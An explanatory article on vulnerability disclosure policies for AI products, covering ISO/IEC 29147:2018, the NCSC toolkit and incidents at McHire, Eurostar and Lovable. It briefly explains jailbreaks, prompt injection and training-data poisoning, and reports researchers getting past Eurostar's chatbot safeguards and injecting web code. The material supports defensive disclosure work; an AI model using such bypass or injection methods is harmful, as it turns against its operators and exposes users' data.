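# Vulnerability disclosure policies for AI systems: contents, response timelines and ISO/IEC 29147:2018

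## What a vulnerability disclosure policy is

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public document in which an organisation tells outsiders how to report security weaknesses in its systems and what it will do with their reports. Often it is a single web page with an address to write to, a list of the systems that people may examine, and some indication of when they can expect an answer. The practice grew up around ordinary software and websites. AI products are partly ordinary software and partly something else, and the practice fits the second part less well than the first.

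In June 2025, two security researchers noticed complaints on Reddit about Olivia, a chatbot that takes job applications for McDonald's. Paradox.ai makes Olivia and its hiring platform, McHire, which 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (Carroll and Curry, 2025) describes what the researchers found there in a few hours. A login page for Paradox.ai staff accepted "123456" as both username and password. After logging in, they found a request that fetched an applicant's file by number. When they lowered the number by one, they received another applicant's name, address and phone number, along with a token that opened that person's conversation with the chatbot. More than 64 million applicants' records were accessible this way.

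Carroll and Curry could find no published contact for such reports, so they resorted to emailing "random people". McDonald's answered within 38 minutes, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening, after a reminder, that it had fixed the flaws. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's later said that the researchers had viewed only five records. But when they sent their first message, Carroll and Curry could not know whether anyone would read it, how long they should wait before warning applicants, or whether they would receive a legal threat in reply. A vulnerability disclosure policy is meant to answer these questions in advance.

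### Vulnerabilities, and who deals with them

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 29147:2018, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, which European standards bodies adopted without changes. The European edition, ISO's *Information technology* (2020), defines a vulnerability as something a product or service does that breaks a "security policy", whether that policy is stated or only implied. The standard's introduction uses a wider wording that includes a "set of conditions" as well as behaviour. This suits AI better, since a model can contain a planted flaw for months before it behaves abnormally.

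The "security policy" in this definition means the rules, written or unwritten, about who may do what with a system, not the disclosure policy. For example, one job applicant may not read another's file, even if nobody has written that rule down.

An incident at Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build software by chatting with an AI, shows why those rules matter. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), anyone could at first read the source code and chat history of projects marked "public". The company intended this, but many customers thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished app. Lovable withdrew the access in steps during 2025, then accidentally restored it in February 2026 with a change to its servers. The access that had been a feature at launch was now a vulnerability because the rule had changed.

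The standard calls anyone who notifies a vendor or coordinator of a potential vulnerability a "reporter", and mentions "finder" as the older name. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and companies deal with each other, distinguishes the two in *Finder* because one person may discover a flaw and a colleague report it. Usually the same person does both, and British guidance usually uses "finder". A finder needs no qualifications. CERT/CC's examples include academics, system administrators, and a five-year-old who got into his father's Xbox Live account by holding down the space bar.

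The vendor is the "individual or organization that is responsible for remediating vulnerabilities", where remediation means a change that removes a vulnerability or reduces its risk. With AI, the vendor is commonly the developer, which builds or adapts the model, or the operator, which deploys it in a product. An outside finder often cannot tell which of them can fix a given vulnerability. Carroll and Curry wrote to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at the same time, which was sensible because Paradox.ai could repair the software and McDonald's could insist on the repair.

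A coordinator is a third party that brings the others together, passes messages and mediates when they disagree. CERT/CC does this professionally, and its help matters most when a flaw is in a component that many companies use in their products. Users are the people and organisations that rely on the product. They need to hear about a vulnerability if they have to install an update, change a password, or work out whether a stranger has read their data.

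### Disclosure and handling

In the standard's usage, vulnerability disclosure covers how a vendor receives outside reports and publishes information about remedies. The work between these two steps is called vulnerability handling. Staff check that the report is valid, rate its severity and assign it to someone (together, triage), then develop and test a fix. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers handling and applies equally to flaws that the vendor's own testers find. "Disclosure" also has a narrower sense, the act of first telling a party about a vulnerability it did not know of, so a finder can "disclose" to a vendor weeks before the public hears anything.

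The distinction helps identify what went wrong when a company's policy fails. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, found weaknesses in the customer chatbot of the rail operator Eurostar and reported them on 11 June 2025. Eurostar had a public disclosure programme. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Eurostar did not reply, that the researchers reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July, and that Eurostar then had "no record" of the report, apparently because it had handed its intake to an outside firm at just that time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a security executive also suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the matter could look like blackmail. This is the finders' account, but it places the failure on the disclosure side, in how Eurostar received the report.

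Lovable had hired HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other organisations, to sort incoming vulnerability reports. It had given HackerOne's staff documents that still described readable public chats as intended behaviour. The staff closed every report on the subject, the first of which arrived on 22 February 2026, and passed none to Lovable's security team. Better wording in the public policy would not have prevented this failure of handling.

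The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a short guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives two reasons for an organisation to invite reports of flaws from people who find them. Attackers may discover the same flaws and use them, and a finder with nowhere to send a report may publish it instead.

### What a policy is not

People also use four other arrangements to report problems with a system to someone who can act on them. These differ in who makes the report, who receives it, and what prompts it.

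| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Occasion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Any outsider tells the vendor | Someone notices a weakness; payment is not part of the bargain | Pen Test Partners reports chatbot flaws to Eurostar |
| Bug bounty | An outsider tells the vendor, for money | The vendor has offered a price for valid reports | OpenAI's bounty, which opened in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000 |
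| Penetration test | Hired testers tell their client | A contract fixes the targets and the dates | A bank pays a firm to attack its support chatbot for two weeks before launch |
| Incident report | The organisation tells a regulator | Something has already gone wrong, and a law requires notice | Under EU data protection law, a company tells the authority about a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours |
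| Internal whistleblowing channel | An employee tells a designated person at the employer | Someone inside believes that colleagues are breaking the law or the company's own rules | An engineer reports that managers released a model without a safety test they had promised |

People most often confuse a vulnerability disclosure policy with a bug bounty. In 2026 the security newsletter Risky Bulletin used the heading "Canada launches bug bounty program" for an item whose text described a vulnerability disclosure programme for the government's networks. An organisation that believes a policy commits it to paying strangers may decide not to have one. The model policy in the NCSC toolkit states that the organisation offers no monetary rewards. A bounty is an addition to a policy, and a vendor can add one years later or never.

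ISO/IEC 29147 covers vulnerability reports that come from outside the vendor, so it excludes penetration tests that are part of the vendor's organised testing. Those testers already know whom to tell and have written permission. A vulnerability disclosure policy has to provide a contact and written permission for people who find a flaw by chance, who otherwise have neither.

The NCSC tells organisations that receive a vulnerability report that they are "not under attack". That is right when the report arrives, but the vendor may later find in its logs that an attacker had already exploited the vulnerability. It then has an incident to report as well as a vulnerability to fix. After fixing its vulnerability, Lovable still had to review which projects other users had opened since 3 February.

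### Private, coordinated and full disclosure

The finder and the vendor also have to decide what the public will learn and when. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists five disclosure philosophies. Three cover the main range of approaches, and the other two are variants that differ in how much detail is released or who sets the date.

Under private disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw and nobody ever publishes it, sometimes because of a non-disclosure agreement. The best argument for this is that publishing a flaw helps attackers, while many flaws would otherwise never harm anyone. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI services that run on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor can fix them for everyone at once without users installing anything. But attackers can find the same flaw themselves, and users whose data was exposed never hear of it. Some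 vendors also prefer private disclosure because they dislike having a long public list of vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* argues that how consistently and promptly a vendor responds is a better indicator of its security than the length of that list.

Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, with little or no warning to the vendor. Historically, researchers did this on the Bugtraq mailing list. The blog post *Vulnerability disclosure* gives three arguments for it: vendors will not fix flaws unless someone forces them to, the people who run the systems cannot defend against flaws they do not know about, and secrecy favours attackers, who have other ways of learning about them. Lovable's history fits this case. Private reports sat for 57 days by the company's own dates, and when a researcher went public on 20 April, a fix followed within two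 hours. (The Stack quotes the researcher as dating the first report to 3 March, which makes it 48 days, but the company's earlier date is probably more reliable because it is less flattering to the company.) Still, the private reports failed because of an outdated document, and publicity helped by getting past the people who relied on it. A working escalation route would have done the same without telling every account holder on the platform where to find the flaw.

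In coordinated disclosure, the finder informs the vendor first and proposes a publication date. The two negotiate, sometimes through a coordinator, and publish together on the agreed date, usually without the details most useful to an attacker. Until then, the flaw is under embargo. This process is meant to respect users' claim both to know about flaws in what they use and to have a remedy when they find out. CERT/CC notes that the process may turn into full disclosure if the parties cannot agree on a date. That possibility is much of the reason slow vendors keep negotiating.

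CERT/CC says it has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since its foundation in 1988. The practice was long known as "responsible disclosure", a name that implied anyone who published early was irresponsible. CERT/CC and Microsoft prefer "coordinated", though some people still reserve "responsible" for cases where the finder alone sets the deadline. Official backing came later. ISO/IEC 29147 was published in 2014 and revised in 2018, the US Department of Commerce convened researchers and vendors in 2015 to agree on voluntary principles, and the EU's NIS2 directive gave member states until 17 October 2024 to publish national policies on coordinated disclosure.

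There is less evidence for this consensus than one might expect. CERT/CC holds that neither total secrecy nor instant publication is best for society. An earlier version of its guidance supports this with a single 2006 article, by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, on whether attacks become more frequent after disclosure. CERT/CC is also a professional coordinator, which may influence its view. The argument for coordination seems sound, but it rests mostly on reasoning rather than data, and it was developed before anyone had to consider language models.

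### The parts of an AI system

Where a weakness lies determines what a finder can report and who can fix it. A product such as a customer-service assistant is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns input into output. Someone may steal a copy of the weights or tamper with them. The model learned from training data, which includes text and other material. An attacker who secretly adds material to this data can give the model a hidden behaviour, and the model's answers may reveal private information from the data.

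Safeguards are measures meant to keep the model from producing harmful output. Some are trained into the model, and others are separate filters on its inputs and outputs. The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to set the model's task and limits. It can leak, and it may contain information the operator wants to keep private. Connected tools let the model act, for instance by searching the web, sending email or looking up an order. A typical weakness is excessive permission, such as when an assistant serving one customer can access every customer's records.

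The rest is ordinary software: login pages, databases, and the code that passes messages between components. Both the McHire and the Lovable flaws were in this software. Carroll and Curry also tried to manipulate the McHire chatbot, Olivia, but failed because it seemed to choose from a fixed list of replies. The Eurostar findings were more mixed. Pen Test Partners got past the chatbot's safeguards, extracted internal system information, and made web code of their choosing appear in its answers, which is a long-known kind of website flaw. An operator can often repair ordinary software in an afternoon. A fault in the weights may require the developer to train the model further, and if the developer has released the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

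Two kinds of attack are particular to language models. A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is an input that a user types to make a model produce output that the developer's safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection usually comes from someone other than the user, who hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because a language model receives instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Many practitioners, including Carroll and Curry, also use "prompt injection" for manipulative text that they type into the chat themselves.

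A prompt injection that sends one customer's data to another almost certainly meets the standard's definition of a vulnerability. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether a rule on what a model may say is a security policy.

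## What ISO/IEC 29147:2018 requires, recommends and leaves optional

The only content ISO/IEC 29147:2018 requires in a vulnerability disclosure policy is the vendor's preferred means of contact. It recommends six other elements and lists two more as optional. Most of the standard covers the work needed to carry out the policy, from checking the mailbox for reports to warning users about a flaw.

ISO and IEC, which publish the standard, strictly use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. These provisions form the normative part of a standard, while explanations and examples are informative. In the introduction, ISO describes the normative part as the minimum for a "functional vulnerability disclosure capability". Vendors can adapt the rest to their needs, since no single process could suit every case.

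These provisions apply to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so an AI company that publishes no contact address and ignores vulnerability reports has not breached the standard. ISO warns that operating without a way to receive reports puts users at greater risk, but a company is obliged to provide one only if a law, a contract or its own promise requires it.

Checking the exact provisions requires buying the 32-page text, which ISO sells for 179 Swiss francs. The free preview of the American edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2019), contains the table of contents, introduction and scope, and the preview of the European edition also includes part of clause 5. For clauses 6 to 9 and the annexes, only the headings and what other public documents report about them are free. The preview of the 2014 edition continues through the clause on policies and most of the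 clause on receiving reports. It is a good guide to what many of the 2018 headings mean, but not to how strict the provisions under them are, because ISO added normative provisions in 2018.

### From preparation to post-release

Clause 5 gives background on what systems, components, products and services are, who takes part in disclosure, and what happens to a report. It uses terms defined in clause 3, and two of those definitions are broad enough to cover AI. A vendor can be the developer, maintainer, supplier, installer or provider of a product or service, so both the company that trains a model and the company that deploys it can qualify. ISO's typical examples of a remediation are a replaced program file, a changed configuration and corrected source code. A new system prompt or output filter is close to a configuration change. Further training of the model is not among the examples, but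 it fits the definition of remediation.

The process has six stages: preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on another firm's model, and a finder discovers that a certain phrasing of a request brings up a stranger's itinerary. If the company has prepared, it already has a policy, a working mailbox and someone who reads the mail. (The policy clause comes last in the standard, but ISO advises vendors to write the policy before they start receiving reports.) At receipt, the company gets the finder's message and acknowledges it.

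ISO (2014) described the later stages. During verification, staff try to reproduce the behaviour, compare it with similar reports, assess its severity and check whether other products have the same flaw. Then they tell the finder whether they consider it a vulnerability. In the next stage they look for the root cause, which here might be that the assistant can query every customer's bookings. They develop a change and test that it works and breaks nothing else.

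For an installed product, the vendor typically issues an update and an advisory, and users install the update. For an online service, the vendor deploys the remediation itself and documents the event. The booking assistant is an online service, as are most AI assistants, so its users have nothing to install and no obvious occasion to learn about the flaw. A vendor may publish an advisory before it has a remedy, particularly if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or people are discussing it publicly.

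After release, the vendor collects feedback and corrects the remediation if it proves incomplete. This stage probably matters more for language models than for most software, because a filter that blocks the reported request may let a rephrased one through.

The embargo has its own heading after the six stages because it can span several of them. The rest of clause 5 covers the exchange of information, confidentiality, advisories, exploitation and risk. The 2014 edition described any attempt to predict whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability as "fraught with uncertainty", so the cautious course is to assume that they will and may already have done so.

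### Receiving and acknowledging reports

Clause 6 covers, in order, the capability to receive reports (6.2.2), monitoring (6.2.3), tracking (6.2.4), acknowledgement (6.2.5), initial assessment, further investigation, ongoing communication, the involvement of a coordinator, and operational security. A summary of the full standard by the car-security company PlaxidityX, *ISO/IEC 29147:2018 Information Technology*, adds that the vendor should have a dedicated lead who can monitor, track and acknowledge reports.

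The 2014 text recommends that vendors provide a secure way to send reports, which may include working attack code. Vendors should also give each report a unique internal identifier and preferably use it in all correspondence about the case. Tracking was already a requirement: it "shall be possible to unambiguously track each report". If relying on a supplier to decide whether something is a vulnerability causes a delay, the vendor should tell the finder.

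Under the 2014 edition, a vendor should send its first reply within the period given in its own policy, and ISO recommended an acknowledgement "within seven calendar days". Because the seven-day limit was a recommendation, a vendor that promised a reply within ten days and met that deadline broke no requirement. ISO withdrew that edition on 24 October 2018.

It is less clear whether clause 6.2.5 of the current edition, which covers acknowledging reports, sets a number of days. Its wording is only in the paid text, and the public documents that describe it give no number. PlaxidityX mentions acknowledgement without a time limit. CERT/CC's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018 Crosswalk*, which matches the standard's clauses to CERT/CC's model of the disclosure process, links 6.2.5 to the messages that the parties exchange and also gives no time limit.

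Indirect evidence from British law suggests that clauses 6.2.2, 6.2.5 and 6.5 of the 2018 edition do not require vendors to publish response times. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) regulations, which cover internet-connected consumer products, let manufacturers meet one of their duties by complying with these clauses. Manufacturers who take this route must also publish when a person who reports a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and when they will receive further updates. This extra duty would be largely redundant if the clauses already required vendors to publish those times. But 6.2.5 could still set a time limit that vendors must observe without publishing it, and the regulations do not show whether it does.

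A company can therefore confidently attribute the seven-day figure only to the withdrawn edition. It can still promise seven days on its own authority, but it should buy and check the 2018 standard before citing it for that number.

### Advisories and coordination

Clause 7 covers the notices that vendors publish about vulnerabilities. ISO defines an advisory as a document or message with vulnerability information "intended to reduce risk", and adds that it should, if possible, explain how to identify and remediate vulnerable systems. The clause lists sixteen elements:

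- identifiers, date and time, title, overview
- affected products, intended audience, localisation (such as translation)
- description, impact, severity, remediation, references
- credit, contact information, revision history, terms of use

The clause also covers when to publish an advisory, how to distribute it, what format to use, and how readers can verify that it is authentic. Authenticity matters for remediations too, because attackers can target users with fake security updates. The 2014 edition recommended that users be able to verify updates and advisories cryptographically.

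Clause 8 covers vulnerabilities that involve more than one vendor. Much of it concerns vendors that play several roles, because a company that builds on someone else's component may receive a report as a vendor and then have to make one as a finder. The 2014 edition called such a company an intermediate vendor. One example was a firm that adds healthcare software to a PC and sells the combination to a doctor. The firm had to report a vulnerability in the PC or its operating system to the supplier, but its customers might need to stop using the machine before the supplier had a fix, and warning them early could reveal the vulnerability to everyone else.

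The travel company is in much the same position if the fault is in the model. It can restrict what the assistant can access, but only the developer can change the weights. ISO has since published a technical report on such cases, ISO/IEC TR 5895. According to BSI's *Cybersecurity multi party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling*, the report applies the six stages to disclosures with several parties and distinguishes coordinating, mitigating and dependent vendors.

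### The policy

The policy clause takes up only pages 22 to 24 of the standard. Five of the six recommended elements and both optional ones begin on the same page, so none of them can be much longer than a short paragraph. The table lists the 2018 elements beside their closest counterparts in the 2014 edition, which divided policy content into minimum and optional aspects.

| Element in 2018 | Level in 2018 | Closest counterpart in 2014 |
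|---|---|---|
| Preferred contact mechanism | Required | Minimum: how to contact the vendor |
| Vulnerability report contents | Recommended | Minimum: useful information for a report |
| Secure communication options | Recommended | Minimum: the same |
| Communication expectations | Recommended | Minimum: the same |
| Scope | Recommended | Minimum, in part: out-of-scope services |
| Publication | Recommended | Optional: how the vendor distributes advisories |
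| Recognition | Recommended | Optional: credit to the finder |
| Legal considerations | Optional | None |
| Disclosure timeline | Optional | Optional, in part: vendor and finder publish together |
| (Not in the policy clause; see 6.2.4) | – | Minimum: how the vendor tracks reports |

The 2014 edition said a policy "should, at least," cover those six aspects. "Should" marks a recommendation, so this minimum was not mandatory. The 2018 edition made one of the six, the contact, a requirement.

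The contact can be simple. The 2014 edition suggested an email address such as security@example.com, a phone number or a web form. With a form, the vendor can make some fields mandatory and feed the answers straight into its database.

The first three recommendations help vendors receive usable reports. A policy should describe the information the vendor would like, which for a product with several suppliers can include whether the finder has already told another vendor. It should offer a secure way to send that information, such as encrypted email or a web form on an encrypted connection. It should also set expectations about communication, which in the 2014 edition included the initial acknowledgement and later status updates.

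Scope tells finders which systems the policy covers. The corresponding item in the 2014 edition was narrower than its name suggests. It dealt with requests the vulnerability team could not handle, such as a customer reporting an attack in progress, and recommended that vendors give a separate contact for them. This advice is still useful for AI companies, whose vulnerability inbox may also receive reports of stolen accounts and complaints about offensive answers.

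Publication concerns how the vendor releases vulnerability information, for example on a web page or a mailing list. Recognition means giving the finder credit. In 2014, ISO advised vendors to check first that the finder wants credit, since some prefer to remain anonymous.

The remaining two elements, legal considerations and a disclosure timeline, are optional. Legal considerations can include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the policy's rules. A disclosure timeline states when information about a vulnerability may become public. **A policy can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 29147:2018 without a disclosure timeline**, and it doesn't have to mention that the vendor has none. The clause on advisories covers publication timing as part of the vendor's work on each case, but doesn't require the policy to announce it.

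In its crosswalk, CERT/CC links the recommended element on communication expectations to default embargoes, the confidentiality periods that apply unless the parties agree on different ones. On that reading, a vendor that follows the recommendation fully might also state how long it normally expects finders to stay silent. This would still be a recommendation, not a requirement.

ISO had some reason to be flexible about dates, because a vendor cannot know in advance how long every fix will take. The travel company could restrict database access in a day, but might wait months for its supplier to retrain a model. Still, a policy can give a default period and allow exceptions. If it gives no period, the finder has to guess. From the required element, Carroll and Curry would have learned where to send their report on McHire. The optional elements cover how long to wait before going public and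 whether to expect a legal threat, which are arguably what a finder most needs to know before deciding whether to report at all.

### The annexes and ISO/IEC 30111

The standard ends with four informative annexes. Annex A contains example policies. PlaxidityX reports that these draw on the policies of Facebook, CERT/CC, Cisco and Rapid7, among others. Annex B lists information to request in a report, and Annex C gives example advisories. Annex D summarises all the standard's normative elements. It adds no requirements, but it is a good starting point for a vendor preparing to follow the standard.

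The companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how a vendor handles a vulnerability between receiving a report and publishing an advisory. ISO writes that 30111 "shall be used in conjunction with" ISO/IEC 29147, so a vendor cannot choose only one.

Much of 30111 is about how a company organises its handling of vulnerabilities. The table of contents of the current edition (ISO, 2019) includes leadership, an internal policy on handling vulnerabilities, and a product security incident response team, which manages reports about a company's products. It also includes legal consultation and the responsibilities of the product division, customer support and public relations. An AI company could use this part to decide in advance whether a report about the model goes to its security engineers or to the people who trained it. The handling policy is separate from the public disclosure policy, and finders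 may never see it.

ISO/IEC 30111 uses the same stages, as the table of contents of its Slovenian edition shows (SIST, 2020). CERT/CC's *ISO/IEC 30111:2019 Crosswalk* lists internally found vulnerabilities under receipt. If the travel company's own testers had found the itinerary flaw, the public disclosure policy would not have applied until the company had something to tell its users.

### Would a single email address be enough?

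If the travel company's entire policy were a line on its website inviting people to send security reports to one email address, it would probably satisfy clause 9. That line would supply the only required element in the clause. The clause's general paragraphs, which are not free to read, may add a duty such as making the policy public, but a line on a public website would presumably meet that too.

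The other clauses would require much more of the company. It has to keep the address working and monitored. Staff have to track, acknowledge and assess each report, investigate where necessary and keep the finder informed. If the model's developer is responsible for the flaw, the company has to deal with another vendor. It also has to consider when and how to inform users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal organisation needed to do all this. Annex D, in the paid text, lists the provisions that determine how many of these tasks are requirements and how many are recommendations. The clauses on receiving reports, acknowledging them and communicating with finders probably contain requirements, because the British regulations treat these as things a manufacturer can comply with or fail to comply with.

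Vendors fell short in different ways in the cases from 2025 and 2026. Paradox.ai apparently lacked even the required element. Eurostar failed at monitoring and tracking. Lovable failed at assessment because its contractor, HackerOne, worked from outdated documents. In 2020, PlaxidityX had described HackerOne's platform as compliant with ISO/IEC 29147. Even if the platform was still compliant in 2026, that could not make up for wrong instructions from Lovable.

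A one-line policy is also a weaker choice for an AI product than for an ordinary website. Someone who finds another customer's itinerary will recognise a security problem, but a user who gets the booking assistant to write instructions for forging a passport may not know whether the company wants to hear about it, and an email address alone won't tell them. The standard recommends that a policy state its scope but doesn't require it, so a company can leave the scope out and still meet the requirement.

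### The 2018 changes and the next edition

According to the foreword to the 2018 edition, ISO's main changes were to add normative provisions and to reorganise and edit the text for clarity. ISO accordingly describes the 2018 edition as giving "requirements and recommendations" rather than the "guidelines" of the 2014 edition. ISO also moved the policy clause from before the material on receiving reports to the end, added preparation to the five earlier stages, and replaced "finder" with "reporter" as the main term.

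The 2018 edition changed the definition of a vulnerability in a way that matters for AI. The 2014 edition defined it as a weakness in software, hardware or an online service "that can be exploited", while the 2018 edition defines it as behaviour that violates a security policy, written or unwritten. Under the newer definition, a dispute over a model's odd behaviour is about whether it broke a rule rather than whether an attacker could exploit it. A vendor can usually settle that more easily in advance, because it can write the rule down.

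ISO confirmed the 2018 edition on 3 May 2024, which kept it current without changing the text. It then marked the standard for revision on 26 September 2025 and registered a revision project on 8 October. The project would widen the standard's scope from vendors who choose to practise disclosure to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", perhaps including coordinators and finders. Participation would remain voluntary.

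The working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 at first had separate drafts for the disclosure and handling standards (*WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025*, 2025). By March 2026 it was combining them to improve clarity and align disclosure with handling (*WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026*, 2026). The combined text is to appear as the third edition of ISO/IEC 30111, which ISO now calls *Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*. The group set 12 June 2026 as the date for an updated draft and 31 July as the deadline for comments (*2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation*, 2026).

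The merged standard probably won't be published for some time. The working group planned 17 months from first working draft to publication for another standard whose revision it proposed at the same meeting. A similar interval from June 2026 would put publication in late 2027, and merging two standards may take longer. A policy written now should cite ISO/IEC 29147:2018 by year, since the number and clause references may change.

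The merger may affect vendors sooner than they expect, because ISO/IEC 29147:2018 refers to ISO/IEC 30111 without a date, which under ISO's rules means the latest edition. If the merged ISO/IEC 30111 is published while ISO/IEC 29147:2018 is still in force, vendors following the 2018 standard will have to use both.

The working group attributes the revision to new regulation, naming the EU's Cybersecurity Act, NIS2 directive and Cyber Resilience Act. It does not mention AI as a reason, although it has separate projects on evaluating the security of AI systems.

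## The NCSC toolkit and the UK guidance that applies it to AI

The NCSC wrote the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* for organisations that have no disclosure process yet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC drew on two years of running a coordination pilot and a vulnerability reporting service. The toolkit is short and free, and it ends with a policy that any organisation can copy, whereas a company that wants to follow ISO/IEC 29147 has to buy the text and write its own policy.

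The toolkit is about websites and does not mention AI. Its current text probably dates from 2022 or 2023, because it cites a specification from April 2022 and describes UK legislation on smart devices as still in development. In 2025, the UK government's guidance on AI security nevertheless referred chatbot operators to it.

### Contact, policy and security.txt

One of the toolkit's three components is communication, meaning a dedicated email address or web form that gets a report to someone who can fix the problem. The NCSC prefers a secure web form, which protects the details in transit and can make some fields mandatory. The form should accept anonymous reports, and each report should automatically get a reference number.

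Another component is the policy, which explains what the organisation expects from finders and what it will do in return. The last is security.txt, a small text file at a standard address on a website. It contains the reporting contact and a link to the policy, and the NCSC recommends putting one on every domain and subdomain. Such a file on the McHire site would have given Carroll and Curry a contact for their report.

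### Five contents and the standard's minimum

The NCSC writes that the ISO standard "defines the minimum requirements" for a policy, and lists five things a basic policy should contain. The table compares these with the levels in the 2018 standard and shows what the NCSC's own template includes.

| Policy element | Level in ISO/IEC 29147:2018 | Among the toolkit's five? | In the template policy? |
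|---|---|---|---|
| How to make contact | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Secure communication options | Recommended | Yes | Only if the organisation inserts a secure link |
| What to include in a report | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| What the finder should expect | Recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Recommended | Yes, as rules on what finders may do | Rules of conduct, but no list of systems |
| Publication | Recommended | No | Briefly |
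| Recognition | Recommended | No | No |
| Legal considerations | Optional | No | Yes |
| Disclosure timeline | Optional | No | No |

The standard's policy clause requires only the contact, so the NCSC's list is not the standard's minimum. The most likely explanation is that the list comes from the 2014 edition, whose "minimum" aspects were these five plus how the vendor tracks reports, which the NCSC covers under communication. The 2014 edition recommended these aspects but did not require them.

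The mistake does little harm to a company drafting a policy, which ends up with more than it needs, but it could lead an auditor to fail a policy that conforms to the standard.

The difference over scope matters more for AI. The NCSC defines scope by conduct, and its template applies to "any vulnerabilities you are considering reporting to us". This wording is broad, but someone who has made a travel company's booking assistant misbehave cannot tell whether the company counts the model's behaviour as a vulnerability, or only flaws in the website around it.

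### Answering a finder

The NCSC gives eight steps for dealing with a report:

1. Reply promptly and thank the finder.
2. Pass the report to whoever is responsible for the affected product. If a third party manages it, discuss the report with them.
3. Avoid making the finder sign a non-disclosure agreement or similar document.
4. Ask politely for any information that is missing.
5. After deciding what to do, tell the finder that the matter is in hand. Technical detail and promised dates are unnecessary.
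6. Send periodic updates if the fix takes time.
7. Tell the finder when the fix is in place, since they may be able to test it.
8. Consider thanking the finder publicly.

Most of this applies to AI unchanged. Eurostar failed at the first step, and HackerOne's staff never passed on the Lovable reports. But the advice about third parties is thin. An outside supplier is a complication for a website but normal for a chatbot built on another company's model, and the chatbot's operator needs to know in advance whom to contact at the developer and how quickly that person will reply.

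The NCSC also describes the states that a report passes through. A report is new until staff have checked that it is valid and rated its severity. It is then triaged, and normally someone takes on the fix. Staff can close a report for four reasons:

- not applicable, for example because it is spam, out of scope or not a security vulnerability
- duplicate, because someone has already reported the vulnerability
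- informative, meaning that it was useful but does not warrant a fix, or that the organisation has decided not to make one
- remediated

Staff validate a report by following the finder's steps, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the report is wrong. Two reports of prompts that get past the same filter may look like duplicates, but a fix for one prompt may not stop the other. It would be safer to link the reports and close them only after testing the fix on both prompts.

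"Not applicable" is the riskiest label. If a finder reports that a model gives instructions for making a weapon, security staff may decide this is not a security vulnerability and close the report. The people responsible for the model's safeguards may then never see it. The NCSC has no label for a report that belongs to another team or company, and an AI vendor should add one.

The toolkit includes response plans for two of the most common kinds of report to the NCSC's own service. One is for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser through a trusted website. The NCSC advises organisations to accept only the characters they expect as input, and to encode what users submit before displaying it, so that browsers treat it as text. The input rule is nearly useless for a chatbot, which has to accept almost any text. Encoding still works if the operator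 applies it to the model's answers, and it would probably have stopped the web code that Pen Test Partners injected into Eurostar's chat window.

### The template policy

The template has five headed parts. In the introduction, the organisation describes itself, asks finders to read the whole policy before reporting, and says it does not pay for reports. In the reporting part, it gives a link or email address and asks for the vulnerability's location, its type and the steps to reproduce it, which should be a "benign, non-destructive, proof of concept".

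Under "What to expect", the organisation promises a response within five working days and aims to triage the report within ten, but it sets no target for the fix. It promises to keep the finder informed and explains that it sets priorities by impact, severity and exploit complexity. Finders may ask about progress no more than once every 14 days. The organisation tells them when it has fixed the vulnerability and may invite them to check the fix.

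The "Guidance" part contains eleven prohibitions. Finders must not:

- break the law, access excessive data, modify data or disrupt services
- use high-intensity invasive or destructive scanning tools, or "attempt or report any form of denial of service"
- report non-exploitable vulnerabilities, departures from best practice or weak encryption settings
- communicate details of a vulnerability by any means not described in the organisation's security.txt
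- deceive or physically attack "staff or infrastructure", or demand money for details

The same part requires finders to comply with data protection rules and to delete any data they retrieved once they no longer need it or within a month of the vulnerability being resolved, whichever comes first. The final part, "Legalities", states that the policy gives no permission to break the law, and it offers no safe harbour.

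The organisation welcomes requests to publish once it has resolved the vulnerability, but the template doesn't cover vulnerabilities that stay unresolved. Taken literally, the rule about channels bars a finder who has heard nothing for a year from publishing or even asking CERT/CC for help, which is closer to private disclosure than to coordinated disclosure.

The NCSC's more recent advice differs. In July 2026 it joined the US agencies CISA and NSA and the Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity centres in issuing CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The five agencies advise against blanket restrictions on disclosure and want policies to include time frames for both remediation and publication. They also offer sample safe harbour wording, but the guidance does not change the UK's Computer Misuse Act, as the newsletter *Policy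 Pulse* (2026) points out. An organisation that copies the toolkit's template today should add at least a publication period.

### Provision 6.4 of the UK Code

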